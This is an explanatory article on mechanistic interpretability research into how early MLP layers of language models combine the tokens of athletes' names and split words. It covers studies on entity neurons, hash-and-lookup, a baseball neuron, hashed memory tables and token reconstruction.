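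Performance dropped significantly, especially when the team cut paths that start at MLP 2. The prediction loss and the overall shift in the model's predictions changed much more than accuracy did. The team had expected this because when many components contribute to the same answer, losing one makes the model less confident but rarely makes a wrong answer more likely than the right one.

This result shows that the five layers do not work entirely in parallel. A reader of the overview by Nanda and colleagues asked whether the layers might all perform the same lookup, each with a different mixture of athletes on its neurons, so that the errors average out. Nanda replied that the path experiment makes this unlikely, because the layers would not need one another's outputs if they worked that way.

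But a layer can depend on an earlier one without receiving any information about the pair. In a hypothetical example from Google DeepMind, MLP 2 always doubles the surname's embedding. Later layers would adapt to the doubled embedding during training, so cutting the path would disrupt them.

For example, suppose a neuron in MLP 3 has weights of 1 on "Michael" and 0.5 on "Jordan", and a bias of -1. MLP 2 has doubled the surname's signal from 1 to 2, so the pre-activation for Michael Jordan is 1 + 0.5 × 2 - 1 = 1. For either name alone it is 0, so the neuron computes an exact AND. When the team replaces MLP 2's output with its average over all athletes, the extra "Jordan" signal almost vanishes because few of the athletes have that surname. The pre-activation falls to about 0.5. Cutting the path therefore halves the neuron's output, even though MLP 2 never combined the two names.

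Unlike the path experiment, the change in excess can distinguish this fixed transformation from a real intermediate step. If MLP 2 only transforms each name separately, the input to MLP 3 is still additive, so MLP 3's neurons have no excess before the GELU. The ratio would then be close to 1, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 23%.

### Nine facts about Michael Jordan

Under the single-step hypothesis, a neuron that helps the model recall Michael Jordan's sport should help just as much with any other fact about him. Collecting more facts about many athletes was difficult, so Google DeepMind found nine facts that the model knew about Jordan. The team mean-ablated the neurons in the five layers one at a time, replacing each neuron's activation at "Jordan" with its average over the last name tokens of all 1,500 athletes. For each fact, they recorded the change in the log-probability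 of the correct answer, using only the first token if the answer had several. They then calculated the correlation, across neurons, between the effects on each pair of facts.

The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the year the NBA drafted Jordan (1984) and the year of an Olympics he took part in (1992). Nanda and colleagues suspect that these two facts share neurons because both answers are years, but they did not predict this in advance. They got similar results when each neuron took its value from 64 randomly chosen athletes in other sports instead of the average.

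This is evidence against neurons that detect "Michael Jordan" and then write every fact the model stores about him. It is much weaker evidence about whether any neuron computes an AND. One group of neurons might combine the two names and write the sport, while another combines them separately and writes the draft year. The nine effects would then be largely unrelated, even though every neuron computed its own AND. The team therefore concludes that if such neurons exist, each writes only some of the facts.

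Interference would lower the correlations even if the hypothesis were true. A neuron that Jordan shares with nine other athletes also writes their teams and draft years, and those extra outputs could hurt one answer about Jordan and leave another unaffected. It is less clear that interference could remove nearly all of the correlation between so many pairs of facts. A few neurons with a large effect on all nine answers should still be visible in the scatter plots, but the team saw no such relationship there.

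The team also mentions that other parts of the model may compensate when one neuron changes, which could hide that neuron's normal role. But under the hypothesis, the neurons contribute independently, so it should be possible to ablate them one at a time. The more serious limitation is that the test covers only one person, who is far more famous than most of the 1,500 athletes.

### Single neurons for single entities

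In a later comment on the project, Nanda called the results fairly negative and favoured other approaches to interpretability. *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) still describes how MLP layers store facts as unclear. The paper constructs MLPs guaranteed to return the right stored value for each key, rather than examining trained models. This shows which weights could store a set of facts, but training may find different ones.

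A more recent study, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026), found something closer to the neurons that the nine-fact test failed to find. It searched seven trained models for neurons that each represent one entity, such as a person or place. The researchers used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name. For each of 200 popular entities, they selected the neuron whose activation was furthest from its usual level and varied least between prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the selected neurons were in layers 0 to 5.

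The researchers then reversed the sign of each neuron's activation and increased its size. When they multiplied the activation of the Barack Obama neuron by -3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at almost 1. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly selective effect.

They also tried the opposite intervention. In 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, they replaced the name with "X" and switched on the entity's neuron at that position. The correct answer was among the model's top five predictions in 63% of cases, compared with 2% when they switched on a different entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which may have inflated the result somewhat.

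A neuron that gives access to several facts about one person resembles what the single-step hypothesis describes, but the two studies are hard to compare. Yona and colleagues used only two questions per entity, compared with nine for Jordan. They also multiplied activations by -3, which can push the model far outside its normal range, whereas Google DeepMind only removed a neuron's response to the name. The studies also used different models. The causal effects were weaker and less consistent outside Qwen2.5-7B, so Pythia may not have such neurons.

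The search also doesn't show whether these neurons compute an AND. All the prompts about Obama contain his full name, and the comparison prompts are general statements, so a neuron that responds to "Obama" after any first name could rank highest. Some of the selected neurons seem to ignore part of the name. Yona and colleagues' search selected the same layer 2 neuron for "Troy" and "Helen of Troy", as it did for "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid". The 48 people on the list include Michael Jackson, whose neuron passed the test for selective effects, but we can't calculate that neuron's excess without measurements on other Michaels and other Jacksons.

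Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" also led to the same neuron, and the names of Paris in several languages likewise shared a neuron of their own. An AND of two particular tokens would miss many of these variants. Each neuron must either accept a wide range of tokens or read a representation of the person or city formed in earlier layers. In the second case, it would inherit its selectivity from that representation. One way to find out is to measure the excess before and after the neuron's activation function.

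## Do early layers scramble token pairs before looking facts up?

The 23% result suggests that many of the neurons that write an athlete's sport read ANDs that earlier layers already computed. Google DeepMind proposed a second hypothesis about those earlier layers, called hash and lookup. The first few of the five MLP layers would turn the sum of two name vectors into a scrambled vector that is nearly unrelated to any other name's vector. The remaining layers would then map each scrambled vector to a sport.

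The term "hashing" comes from computing, where a hash function turns an input into a random-looking output, so even similar inputs get very different outputs. A hash table uses that output as the address for storing data. In the same way, the lookup layers would contain all the facts about athletes, and the hashing layers none.

### Why scrambled names are easier to look up

The simplest lookup neuron for basketball has input weights equal to the sum of all basketball players' vectors. Its pre-activation for a name is then the sum of that name's overlaps (dot products) with each player's vector. Suppose Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan are the only players, every first name and surname has its own perpendicular direction, and every full name's vector has length 1. Two names that share one token then have an overlap of 0.5.

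| Name | Pre-activation with plain sums | Pre-activation with scrambled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 + 0 = 1 | about 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 + 1 = 1 | about 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | about 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | about 0 |

Plain sums therefore cause the unwanted pairings described earlier. Scrambling removes this problem because it leaves Michael Jordan's vector no closer to Michael Duncan's than to anyone else's.

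Even perfect hashing would leave small overlaps between the scrambled vectors. Two random directions in Pythia 2.8B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative. If the neuron's weights are the sum of 500 scrambled vectors, these overlaps add up to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.44, compared with a signal of 1. The neuron's ROC AUC would then be about 0.95, so it would still make some mistakes.

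The hashing stage doesn't have to distinguish real names from made-up ones. Google DeepMind expects even an MLP with random weights to hash reasonably well, so training would mostly have to shape the lookup stage. That stage could use different neurons for different facts, such as one for basketball players and another for people who play in Chicago. This would explain why the neurons behind the nine facts about Michael Jordan had so little in common.

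In its strong form, the hypothesis makes three predictions:

- A linear probe for sport learns nothing from the hashing layers and suddenly improves when lookup begins.
- The hashing layers treat real and invented names alike.
- The hashing layers break the linear structure of their input, so that the four-name identity no longer holds.

The team didn't expect the strong form of the hypothesis to be true, because even if a model hashed names blindly at some point in training, further training would tend to make the vectors of known names more prominent. In a partial version, the hashing layers already contain some linearly readable information about sport, which the lookup layers then greatly strengthen.

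### Sport information appears gradually

To test the first prediction, the team took two-token names and recorded the residual stream of the extracted model after each layer. For each layer, they trained a logistic regression probe and tested it on held-out names. They repeated this with ten random splits because the small number of names made the results noisy.

Testing the probe on held-out names is essential because there are fewer names than dimensions. A probe could therefore learn the sport of every training name even from completely scrambled vectors, but it couldn't apply what it had learned to a new name.

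Before any of the five layers, the probe was right about 50% of the time on the summed name vectors, compared with 33% for guessing, because some athletes have a name token that reveals their sport. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, and probes on the full model gave similar results. Pure hashing would preserve the information from these tokens, since each layer adds its output to the stream. But it shouldn't raise accuracy, so layers 2 to 4 do more than scramble.

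There was also a clear jump between layers 4 and 5, which suggests layer 5 is partly specialised for lookup. A single neuron that responds to baseball players accounts for only part of the jump.

### Known names produce larger outputs

To test the second prediction, the team combined every single-token first name in its data with every single-token surname and sorted the resulting names into known and unknown. Some of the unknown names probably belong to real people, but spot checks suggested that this made little difference. The team then compared the lengths of the MLP layers' output vectors. Under pure hashing, the lengths should be the same for both groups, but known names produced longer vectors.

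Both groups contain the same first names and surnames, which largely rules out individual tokens as the explanation. But the difference may not come from looking up a sport. Known names also produced longer vectors in the second MLP layer (MLP 1), which the extracted model leaves out. The team found that MLP 1 mainly affects whether later attention heads recognise the name as an athlete's and extract a sport, rather than which sport they extract.

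A model can respond to a name as familiar without having reliable facts to retrieve. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model, on famous, obscure and invented athletes. The degree to which MLP activations were concentrated in a few neurons distinguished famous athletes from obscure real ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. Name length can't explain a signal this strong, because token count separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.68. Yet when asked who the 42 famous athletes were, the smallest model gave consistently correct answers for none of them, and the largest for 19.

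Familiarity may also be easier to detect after the early layers. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find some features in Gemma 2 that are active for known entities and others that are active for unknown ones. The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers.

### Swapping the surnames

The third prediction can be tested with the four names from the linear identity. Let m be the output vector of one MLP layer. For a pair of known athletes, the team calculated the distance between two midpoints, which is the length of

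D = [m(Michael Jordan) + m(Tim Duncan)]/2 - [m(Michael Duncan) + m(Tim Jordan)]/2

If the layer preserves linear structure, D is zero. To scale D, the team divided it by the distance they got after replacing the two swapped names with arbitrary unknown names. A score near 100% means Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan are no closer to the real pair than random names are.

Doubling D and rearranging the terms gives

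2D = m(Michael Jordan) - m(Tim Jordan) - m(Michael Duncan) + m(Tim Duncan)

This is the non-linear excess for Michael Jordan, with Tim as the only alternative first name and Duncan as the only alternative surname. It is a vector containing the excess of each entry of the layer's output. Taking a weighted sum of the entries of 2D gives the excess of the same weighted sum of the outputs. The test therefore covers every linear readout of the layer, but it uses only the vector's length, which doesn't distinguish an AND from an OR.

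Squaring the scores makes them easier to interpret. We can split each output into a part for the first name, a part for the surname and a remainder specific to the pair, as Houghton and colleagues did for words and their grammatical classes. The first two parts cancel in D, but no part cancels when unrelated names replace the swapped ones. If the remainders of different names are unrelated, the squared score is the remainder's share of the total variation between names.

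| Vector | Score | Approximate share specific to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs, layers 2 to 6 | mostly 60-70% | 36-49% |
| MLP outputs with shuffled weights | 20-40% | 4-16% |
| Residual stream after layer 2 | about 30% | 9% |
| Residual stream after layer 6 | about 50% | 25% |

The layers clearly break linear structure, but they are far from hashing the pairs perfectly. More than half of the variation in their outputs, and about three quarters of the variation in the residual stream after layer 6, still behaves like a sum of separate contributions from the two names.

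The team also swapped the surnames of unknown people and saw no significant change. This supports hashing, because a layer that only looked up stored facts would be unlikely to treat invented pairs this way.

Google DeepMind takes the lower scores with shuffled weights as evidence that training has shaped these layers to break linear structure. Breaking it may require very little training, since changing the thresholds of random neurons already makes a large difference to the score. If the vectors for first names and surnames are perpendicular and equally long, a layer of ReLU neurons with random weights and no bias has an expected score of about 38%. Raising every neuron's threshold by one standard deviation of its pre-activation, so that it fires for about one name in six, increases the score to 62%. The large negative biases that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia's early layers could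 also raise the score this way. Shuffling breaks the match between each neuron's weights and its bias, which may be enough to lower the score.

The test also doesn't separate the pair terms a layer adds from those already in its input. Only MLP 2 receives a plain sum, and it scored slightly lower than the later layers, whose inputs contain pair terms from MLP 2.

Breaking linear structure can also create features that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues found sparse autoencoder features such as "the token 'the' in mathematical texts". Google DeepMind points out that if a model represents "mathematical text" and "the" linearly, an MLP layer will probably respond to the combination in some way, even if nothing later in the model uses that response.

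### The baseball neuron

The lookup is spread over many neurons, but the team found one with a recognisable role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 (L5N6045) is more active for baseball players than for other athletes, with a ROC AUC of 89.3%. It raises the score for baseball and lowers that for football through L16H20, the main head that reads out the sport.

When the team mean-ablated this neuron, the full model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284, so the typical probability of the correct answer fell from about 85% to 75%. Zero-ablating it instead raised the loss to 0.559 and lowered the probability to about 57%.

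The neuron partly amplifies information that is already there. Its input weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456 with its output weights, so it partly reads the same direction that it writes. The input weights also have a similarity of 0.22 with the direction that promotes baseball through L16H20 and 0.184 with the direction that promotes baseball over the other sports. For random directions, the similarity would be around 0.02.

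The team removed these three directions from the neuron's input weights to see what else it reads. Its ROC AUC fell only from 88.7% to 83%, so it must also use information elsewhere in the stream to pick out baseball players, and add that information to the baseball signal. However, this information need not be a scrambled name. Layers 2 to 4 might represent baseball along another direction, in which case the neuron would convert one baseball signal into another rather than look up a fact.

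Outside the list of athletes, the neuron is less specific to baseball. In news articles it was active in baseball contexts and, to some extent, for other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia it also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". One reader suggested that it fired on "goal" because the neuron suppresses American football, and goalkeeping indicates soccer. The team couldn't easily identify the article with "External Links", so they couldn't rule out that it was about baseball.

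### An experiment that misled its authors

The team tested whether the baseball neuron looks up individual athletes or only amplifies a baseball signal from earlier layers. To remove what each athlete's residual stream vector had in common with the others, they kept only the part perpendicular to all the other athletes' vectors. Projecting out about 1,500 vectors removes roughly 60% of the 2,560 dimensions. If the neuron could still recognise baseball players from what was left, it seemed that it must be using information unique to each person.

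The neuron's ROC AUC on these remainders was about 60%, well below its normal value but above the 50% expected by chance. A shared baseball signal could also produce this result.

A small example shows the problem. Let the first of three coordinates be the baseball signal, and let two baseball players have the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). To remove what the first player shares with the second, we subtract half of the second vector:

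(1, 1, 0) - 0.5 × (1, 0, 1) = (0.5, 1, -0.5)

Half of the baseball signal is still there. The second player's vector mixes the signal with a personal part, so removing that mixture doesn't remove the signal completely. With more players, less of the signal remains, but some is left as long as each player's personal part points in a new direction. ROC AUC depends only on how the athletes are ranked, so even a weak leftover signal can raise it above 50%.

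The experiment therefore can't distinguish lookup from amplification. The team says its evidence broadly supports the partial version of hash and lookup, but calls that version extremely hard to falsify. Almost any mixture of scrambling and early sport information would fit it.

### An embedding table for names

The team's best guess is that early MLP layers act as a multi-token embedding. Just as the ordinary embedding table maps a single token to a vector, these layers would map a whole name, such as "Michael Jordan", to a vector from which later layers can read his sport, team and other attributes with linear projections. The team suspects that these layers contain little more structure to find, and recommends studying the vectors they produce instead.

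Google DeepMind supports this view with an argument about memorisation. It distinguishes microfeatures, which apply to a single example (such as "is Michael Jordan"), from macrofeatures, which apply to many (such as "the first name is George"). In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature available in the input helps to predict the answer. If one did, the model could use it to make better guesses about new examples, and the task would not be pure memorisation. There is therefore no reason to expect the intermediate steps of the lookup to represent meaningful general properties.

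A neuron in such a network still has an exact description. If it outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, we can write it as 3 × "is LeBron James" + 1 × "is Aaron Judge", plus a similar term for every other athlete. But this description is only a lookup table for one neuron, and adding up the tables for all the neurons gives back the table of athletes and sports we started with.

The argument gives a reason why a readable mechanism might not exist, but it doesn't rule one out. A neuron for one person has a simple description even though it represents a microfeature, as with the entity neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. Yona and colleagues recovered facts for 41 of 79 entities by activating a single neuron, and for only one more when they activated the top five. Looking inside that model, at least, revealed something simple for some well-known entities.

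Recalling an athlete's sport isn't pure memorisation either. Surnames and the cultural origin of names offer some clues, and an athlete's sport is related to their team and league. Google DeepMind calls such cases memorisation with rules of thumb, and agrees that a model could represent the rules in a meaningful way. The team also says that small networks it trained to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of integers were no easier to interpret, but it didn't publish those experiments.

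The other half of the view, that the resulting vectors are linearly readable, has more support. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) found that linear methods can tell entities apart using information from early layers, even in a space of only 20 dimensions. Two random directions in 20 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.22, so telling entities apart doesn't require the nearly unrelated vectors that strong hashing would produce.

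In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers with freely learned embeddings on random facts about 4,096 single-token subjects. Each subject's learned embedding contained all its answers in linear form, and the MLP only selected the one that answered the question. To check this, they froze the trained MLP and wrote new facts into the embeddings, and the model could recall many of them without further training.

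They also trained models with fixed random embeddings, which resemble perfectly scrambled names. With 16 facts per subject, these models needed 512 dimensions for perfect recall, while 128 were enough with learned embeddings. A probe on the random embeddings performed at chance, which is also what strong hashing predicts for probes on Pythia's early layers. Evidently, training tends to produce vectors that already contain the answers when it can, and the team doubted pure hashing for a similar reason.

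A two-token name has no entry in the embedding table, so early layers would have to build a vector for it. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained probes to read attributes of people from the layers of five pretrained models. The mean reciprocal rank of the correct answer (1 if it always comes first) rose from 0.44 at layer 0 to 0.69 at the best layer. That layer was usually 50% to 80% of the way through the network, much later than layer 6 of Pythia's 32. Early layers may therefore create only a first version of the multi-token embedding, which later layers improve.

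### Does lookup need a separate hashing stage?

In theory, one MLP layer can both scramble token pairs and look facts up. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves this for a network with one hidden layer whose input is the sum of two random embeddings from perpendicular subspaces, much like a first name plus a surname. The network can return any chosen answer for each combination if the number of weights is at least proportional to the number of combinations, up to logarithmic factors.

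*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a layer that can do both hashing and lookup. Each gated neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input, using random weights that don't depend on the facts. The output weights store the facts as a sum over all keys, where each key's answer is multiplied by the neurons' response to that key.

The multiplication approximately squares the overlap between any two inputs. As plain sums, Michael Jordan and the invented name Michael Duncan have an overlap of 0.5, which squaring reduces to 0.25. If the layer stores "basketball" for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it returns basketball with a strength of 1 for both real names, but only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for Michael Duncan. Without the squaring, all three would get 1. A second squaring would reduce the strength for Michael Duncan to 0.125, which is one possible advantage of hashing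 across several layers.

Garcia and colleagues also prove a bound on how clearly the right answer stands out from the others. It includes a "key crowding penalty", which grows when the stored keys activate similar combinations of neurons. Names that share tokens would increase this penalty, and better hashing would reduce it. Real models may be limited in how much they can hash, because attention delivers slightly noisy inputs, and a layer that scrambled every small difference would also scramble differences caused by noise.

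Layers can also store facts efficiently without hashing. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built layers that map each key to a compressed code for its answer, then expand that code with a linear step. The codes describe the answer instead of the name, so a probe could read the sport from them directly. We therefore can't use storage efficiency alone to tell which method Pythia learned.

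### Models with a built-in hash table

Some recent models have an actual hash table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a DeepSeek module that applies several fixed hash functions to the last few tokens, such as "Michael Jordan", to select rows from large tables of learned vectors. Two token pairs may share a row in one table, but rarely in all of them. A gate compares the retrieved vectors with the current residual stream and suppresses them if they don't fit the context.

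The hash functions don't depend on which names are real or which tokens those names share, and the tables hold all the information. Engram therefore separates hashing from lookup as cleanly as the strong hypothesis proposes, and its output is an embedding for a group of tokens.

Cheng and colleagues argue that ordinary models waste their early layers on rebuilding such a table through computation. They compared a 27-billion-parameter model containing Engram with one of the same size that used the same amount of computation. The Engram model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. The researchers infer from comparing the two models' internal vectors that Engram does this work in place of the early layers, which leaves more of the network for reasoning.

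Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, examined two newer models with hashed tables, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Setting the DeepSeek model's tables to zero lowered its accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure entities, by 36.8 points from about 52%. Its answers were still well formed, but the facts were wrong. In a question about the author of the novel *The Pianoplayers*, the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers".

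These models show that hash and lookup works well when engineers build it in. They are weaker evidence about Pythia, because a model trained with tables will learn to store its facts there. Pythia had no tables, so it had to use the same MLP layers to separate names and to store facts about them. The probes and the swap test suggest that these two processes overlap from layer 2 onwards.

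## How do models rebuild a word that has been split into two tokens?

Llama 2-7B's tokenizer treats "poor" as one token, but a researcher can also feed the model "po" followed by "or". If the model combines the pieces, the vector at "or" should come to resemble the one it computes for "poor" as a single token. Names like "Michael Jordan" don't allow this comparison, because they have no entry in the embedding table and so researchers can't say exactly which vector the model should produce. Busigin and Pinter used the comparison to find out which parts of the model combine the pieces.

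### Scoring the rebuilt word

Their score, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between those two vectors at the second-to-last layer. It tracks the model's behaviour fairly well. The model's top prediction for the next token matches its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth. The split "ad|vanced" scores high, and the model continues it with words such as "technology". After "advance|d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

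The researchers then collected pairs of splits in which one succeeds and the other fails:

- In 6,409 pairs, only the first token differs. For example, "po|or" has a canonicity of 0.91 and "err|or" has 0.48.
- In 6,254 pairs, only the second token differs. For example, "fo|lder" has a canonicity of 0.94 and "fo|od" has 0.51.

"Poor" and "error" share the second token "or", so both runs start with the same embedding at that position, and any later difference there must have come from the first token through attention. "Folder" and "food" share the first token "fo", so the difference should come mostly from how the model processes "lder" and "od".

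### Patching one component at a time

For each pair, Busigin and Pinter patched one component's output at the second token and measured how much closer the patch brought the failed run to the successful word. At 0% the patch has no effect, and at 100% the "err|or" run is as similar to "poor" as the "po|or" run is.

| Patched component | Poor/error pairs | Folder/food pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention | 53% | 1% |
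| Layer 1 MLP | at most 28% | 53% |

Patching the attention output also changes the model's predictions. The share of "err|or" runs whose top prediction matches the one for "poor" rises from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for the successful splits. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word instead closed only 8% of the gap in canonicity.

Three of the layer's heads produce most of the attention effect. Patching only head 27 closes 17% of the gap, while patching the other two, 24 and 28, closes 7%. Patching all three closes 39%, which is 15 percentage points more than the sum of those effects, so something after the heads responds more than proportionally to a stronger signal. MLP neurons with thresholds would do this, but layer normalisation might too, as might the cosine similarity itself, because it is a non-linear measure.

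Busigin and Pinter infer from these results that attention in layer 1 brings in a signal that identifies the first token, and that the MLP in the same layer then combines this signal with the second token.

### Two of the four cells

The patching results show that the layer 1 MLP matters, but not that it computes a pair term. A patch transfers the layer's whole output, including whatever depends on "lder" alone. Because "lder" narrows the word down to "folder", "holder", "shoulder" and a few others, an MLP that only added the effects of the two tokens could still move "food" some way towards "folder". Busigin and Pinter also patched in the MLP output from unrelated words, which closed 12% of the gap, but those words generally don't contain "lder", so this control doesn't rule out an effect of "lder" alone. A stricter control would use the output from "ho|lder".

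Conveniently, "fo" and "ho" both form real words with "lder" and "od", so they can fill all four cells. Here are two hypothetical neurons:

| Neuron | folder | food | holder | hood | Excess for "folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both neurons output 1 more on "folder" than on "food", and 1 more on "folder" than on "holder". Comparing two words that share a token therefore does not show whether a neuron computes a sum or an AND. Calculating the excess requires the neuron's outputs on all four words.

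Ablation has a similar limitation. Setting the layer 1 MLP's output at the second token to zero lowers the canonicity of successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78. But ablating the layer 0 MLP does comparable damage, even though the patching results suggest that the second position has not yet received useful information about the first token. Much of the layer 0 damage must therefore come from disrupting how the model processes the second token on its own, and some of the layer 1 damage could too.

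The missing experiment would pair each of many first tokens with each of many second tokens and compute the excess of every neuron in layer 1. Llama 2 has gated neurons, so the experiment would measure the excess in the gate's weighted sum, in the second weighted sum and in the output. If the excess is near zero in both sums but large in the output, the neuron computed the pair term itself. Including invented combinations such as "err|lder" would show whether large excesses are specific to real words.

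Single-token words also make it possible to measure how large a pair term the model needs. Let V be the vector for an intact word near the end of the network. The target is then

V(folder) - V(food) - V(holder) + V(hood)

This expression would be zero if the meaning of each of the four words were the sum of its pieces. Computing the same expression for the split words after each layer would show where the pair term appears and how close it gets to the target.

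The closest existing test uses two-word phrases instead of split words. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) extended the compound-word tests of Gurnee and colleagues to 1,500 phrases. The neurons chosen for these phrases detected them with a mean ROC AUC of 0.988, but the text that activated each neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. The strongest triggers for neuron 111 in Pythia 70M were also mostly other text. For features from a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate an MLP layer using few active features, the top-activating text contained the phrase 75.6% of the time. For neurons in one mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, the figure was 20.1%, so the result may depend on how many neurons a model has. The study does not report the excess, so the neurons could be shared ANDs or plain sums.

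### Does a smooth response rule out lookup?

Busigin and Pinter's second conclusion about the MLP concerns the theory that MLP layers work as key-value memories, which Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). In this theory, a neuron's input weights act as a key that matches certain inputs, and its output weights are the value it adds to the stream. Gurnee and colleagues describe a possible example, a neuron whose key matches "Eiffel" and "Tower" together and whose value is "in Paris". With a suitable threshold, this neuron computes the AND of the two tokens.

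To test whether the layer 1 MLP retrieves discrete key-value entries, Busigin and Pinter multiplied its output by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1, then declined. The curve had no threshold, plateau or step, so they concluded that the MLP does not retrieve discrete entries.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because α is applied after the neurons have already responded. If x is the stream that the MLP reads, the layer produces

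x + α × (sum of each neuron's activation × its output weights)

The activations depend on x, which stays the same for every α, so each neuron keeps the same activation whether or not it had crossed its threshold. Changing α only moves the result along a straight line.

Even a perfect lookup would produce a smooth curve. Suppose a single neuron outputs exactly 1 on "po|or" and 0 on everything else, and adds a stored vector for "poor". Let x have length 1 and the stored vector length 0.8, at right angles to x, and let the intact word's vector be their sum. The cosine similarity to the intact word is then:

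| α | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

These values also rise from 0.78 to a peak at α = 1 and then fall, although the neuron is entirely discrete. (The peak is 1 instead of 0.95 because the example leaves out the later layers and all other sources of error.) The experiment does suggest that later layers have no sharp cut-off for how much of the MLP's output they need, at least on average. Individual words could still have cut-offs at different values of α, which averaging would hide.

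A better experiment would vary the input to the MLP, for example by multiplying the signal from "po" by a factor β between 0 and 1. Even then, a smooth response wouldn't rule out an AND. When "or" is present, the neuron ReLU(A + B - 1) outputs ReLU(β + 1 - 1) = β, which is a straight line. When another token replaces "or", the output is zero for every β. The AND is visible only in this second case, so this experiment also needs all four cells.

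In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) similarly moved the residual stream after the first layer gradually from its value for one prompt to its value for another. When the prompts called for different continuations, the final output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. During such a transition in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer switched sign. In untrained models, which contain the same kinds of neurons, the output changed almost linearly. The overall shape of the output curve is therefore a poor guide to what single neurons do.

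Busigin and Pinter also reject a stricter version of lookup than the one Geva and colleagues proposed. Geva and colleagues described a memory that mixes many entries, each weighted by how strongly its neuron activates. In their 16-layer model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual neuron's value.

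### Word-level lookup in later layers

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) argue that MLP layers store an "inner lexicon" of words that the tokenizer splits. They call it a soft lexicon because several vectors combine to form a word and the model may retrieve the same word in more than one layer. To look for this lexicon, they split single-token words in Llama 2-7B and compared the vector at the last piece with every entry in the embedding table. At layer 15, the nearest entry was the original word in more than 80% of cases.

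The team then split words such as "eating" into "eat|ing" and identified the MLP outputs at "ing" that most resembled the whole word. These came from about 5% of the layers for each word. Removing them cut the share of recovered words from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number at random had little effect. This test is partly circular because the team selected the outputs with the same kind of comparison it used to measure success. In a second test that avoids this problem, the team split the names of countries and asked the model for their capitals. Accuracy was 88% with nothing removed, 74% with random outputs removed, and 41% with the outputs resembling the country's name removed.

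Busigin and Pinter removed the same layer for every word, whereas Kaplan and colleagues chose layers separately for each word. This difference could explain why their results seem to conflict: Busigin and Pinter found that ablating any single MLP layer after layer 3 leaves canonicity above 0.93. If the model retrieves "eating" in one layer and "nation" in another, removing any one layer affects only some words and barely changes the average.

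The two studies may therefore describe successive steps, in which layer 1 begins to combine the tokens and later layers add a more complete representation of the word. Neither study shows which neurons compute the AND themselves and which receive it from earlier layers, as many neurons appear to do when a model recalls which sport an athlete plays.

### Positional encoding and the first step

Busigin and Pinter found both stages in all twelve models they tested, but at varying depths. They measured the depth by patching the whole residual stream at the second token in poor/error pairs, one layer at a time, and then repeated this with words split into more tokens.

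| Positional encoding | Models | Gap closed after layer 1 | Layer reaching 80%, two tokens | Layer reaching 80%, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 52-83% | 1-3 | 5-6 |
| ALiBi (a penalty for distance) | 1 | 51% | 5 | 17 |
| Learned absolute positions | 5 | 2-26% | 5-10 | 11-17 |

Model width, parameter count and training data don't separate the groups this cleanly. The researchers suggest that rotary encoding lets a head select the previous token directly, while a model with learned positions must first compute which token is adjacent. They haven't tested this explanation. Doing so would require training models that differ only in their position encoding.

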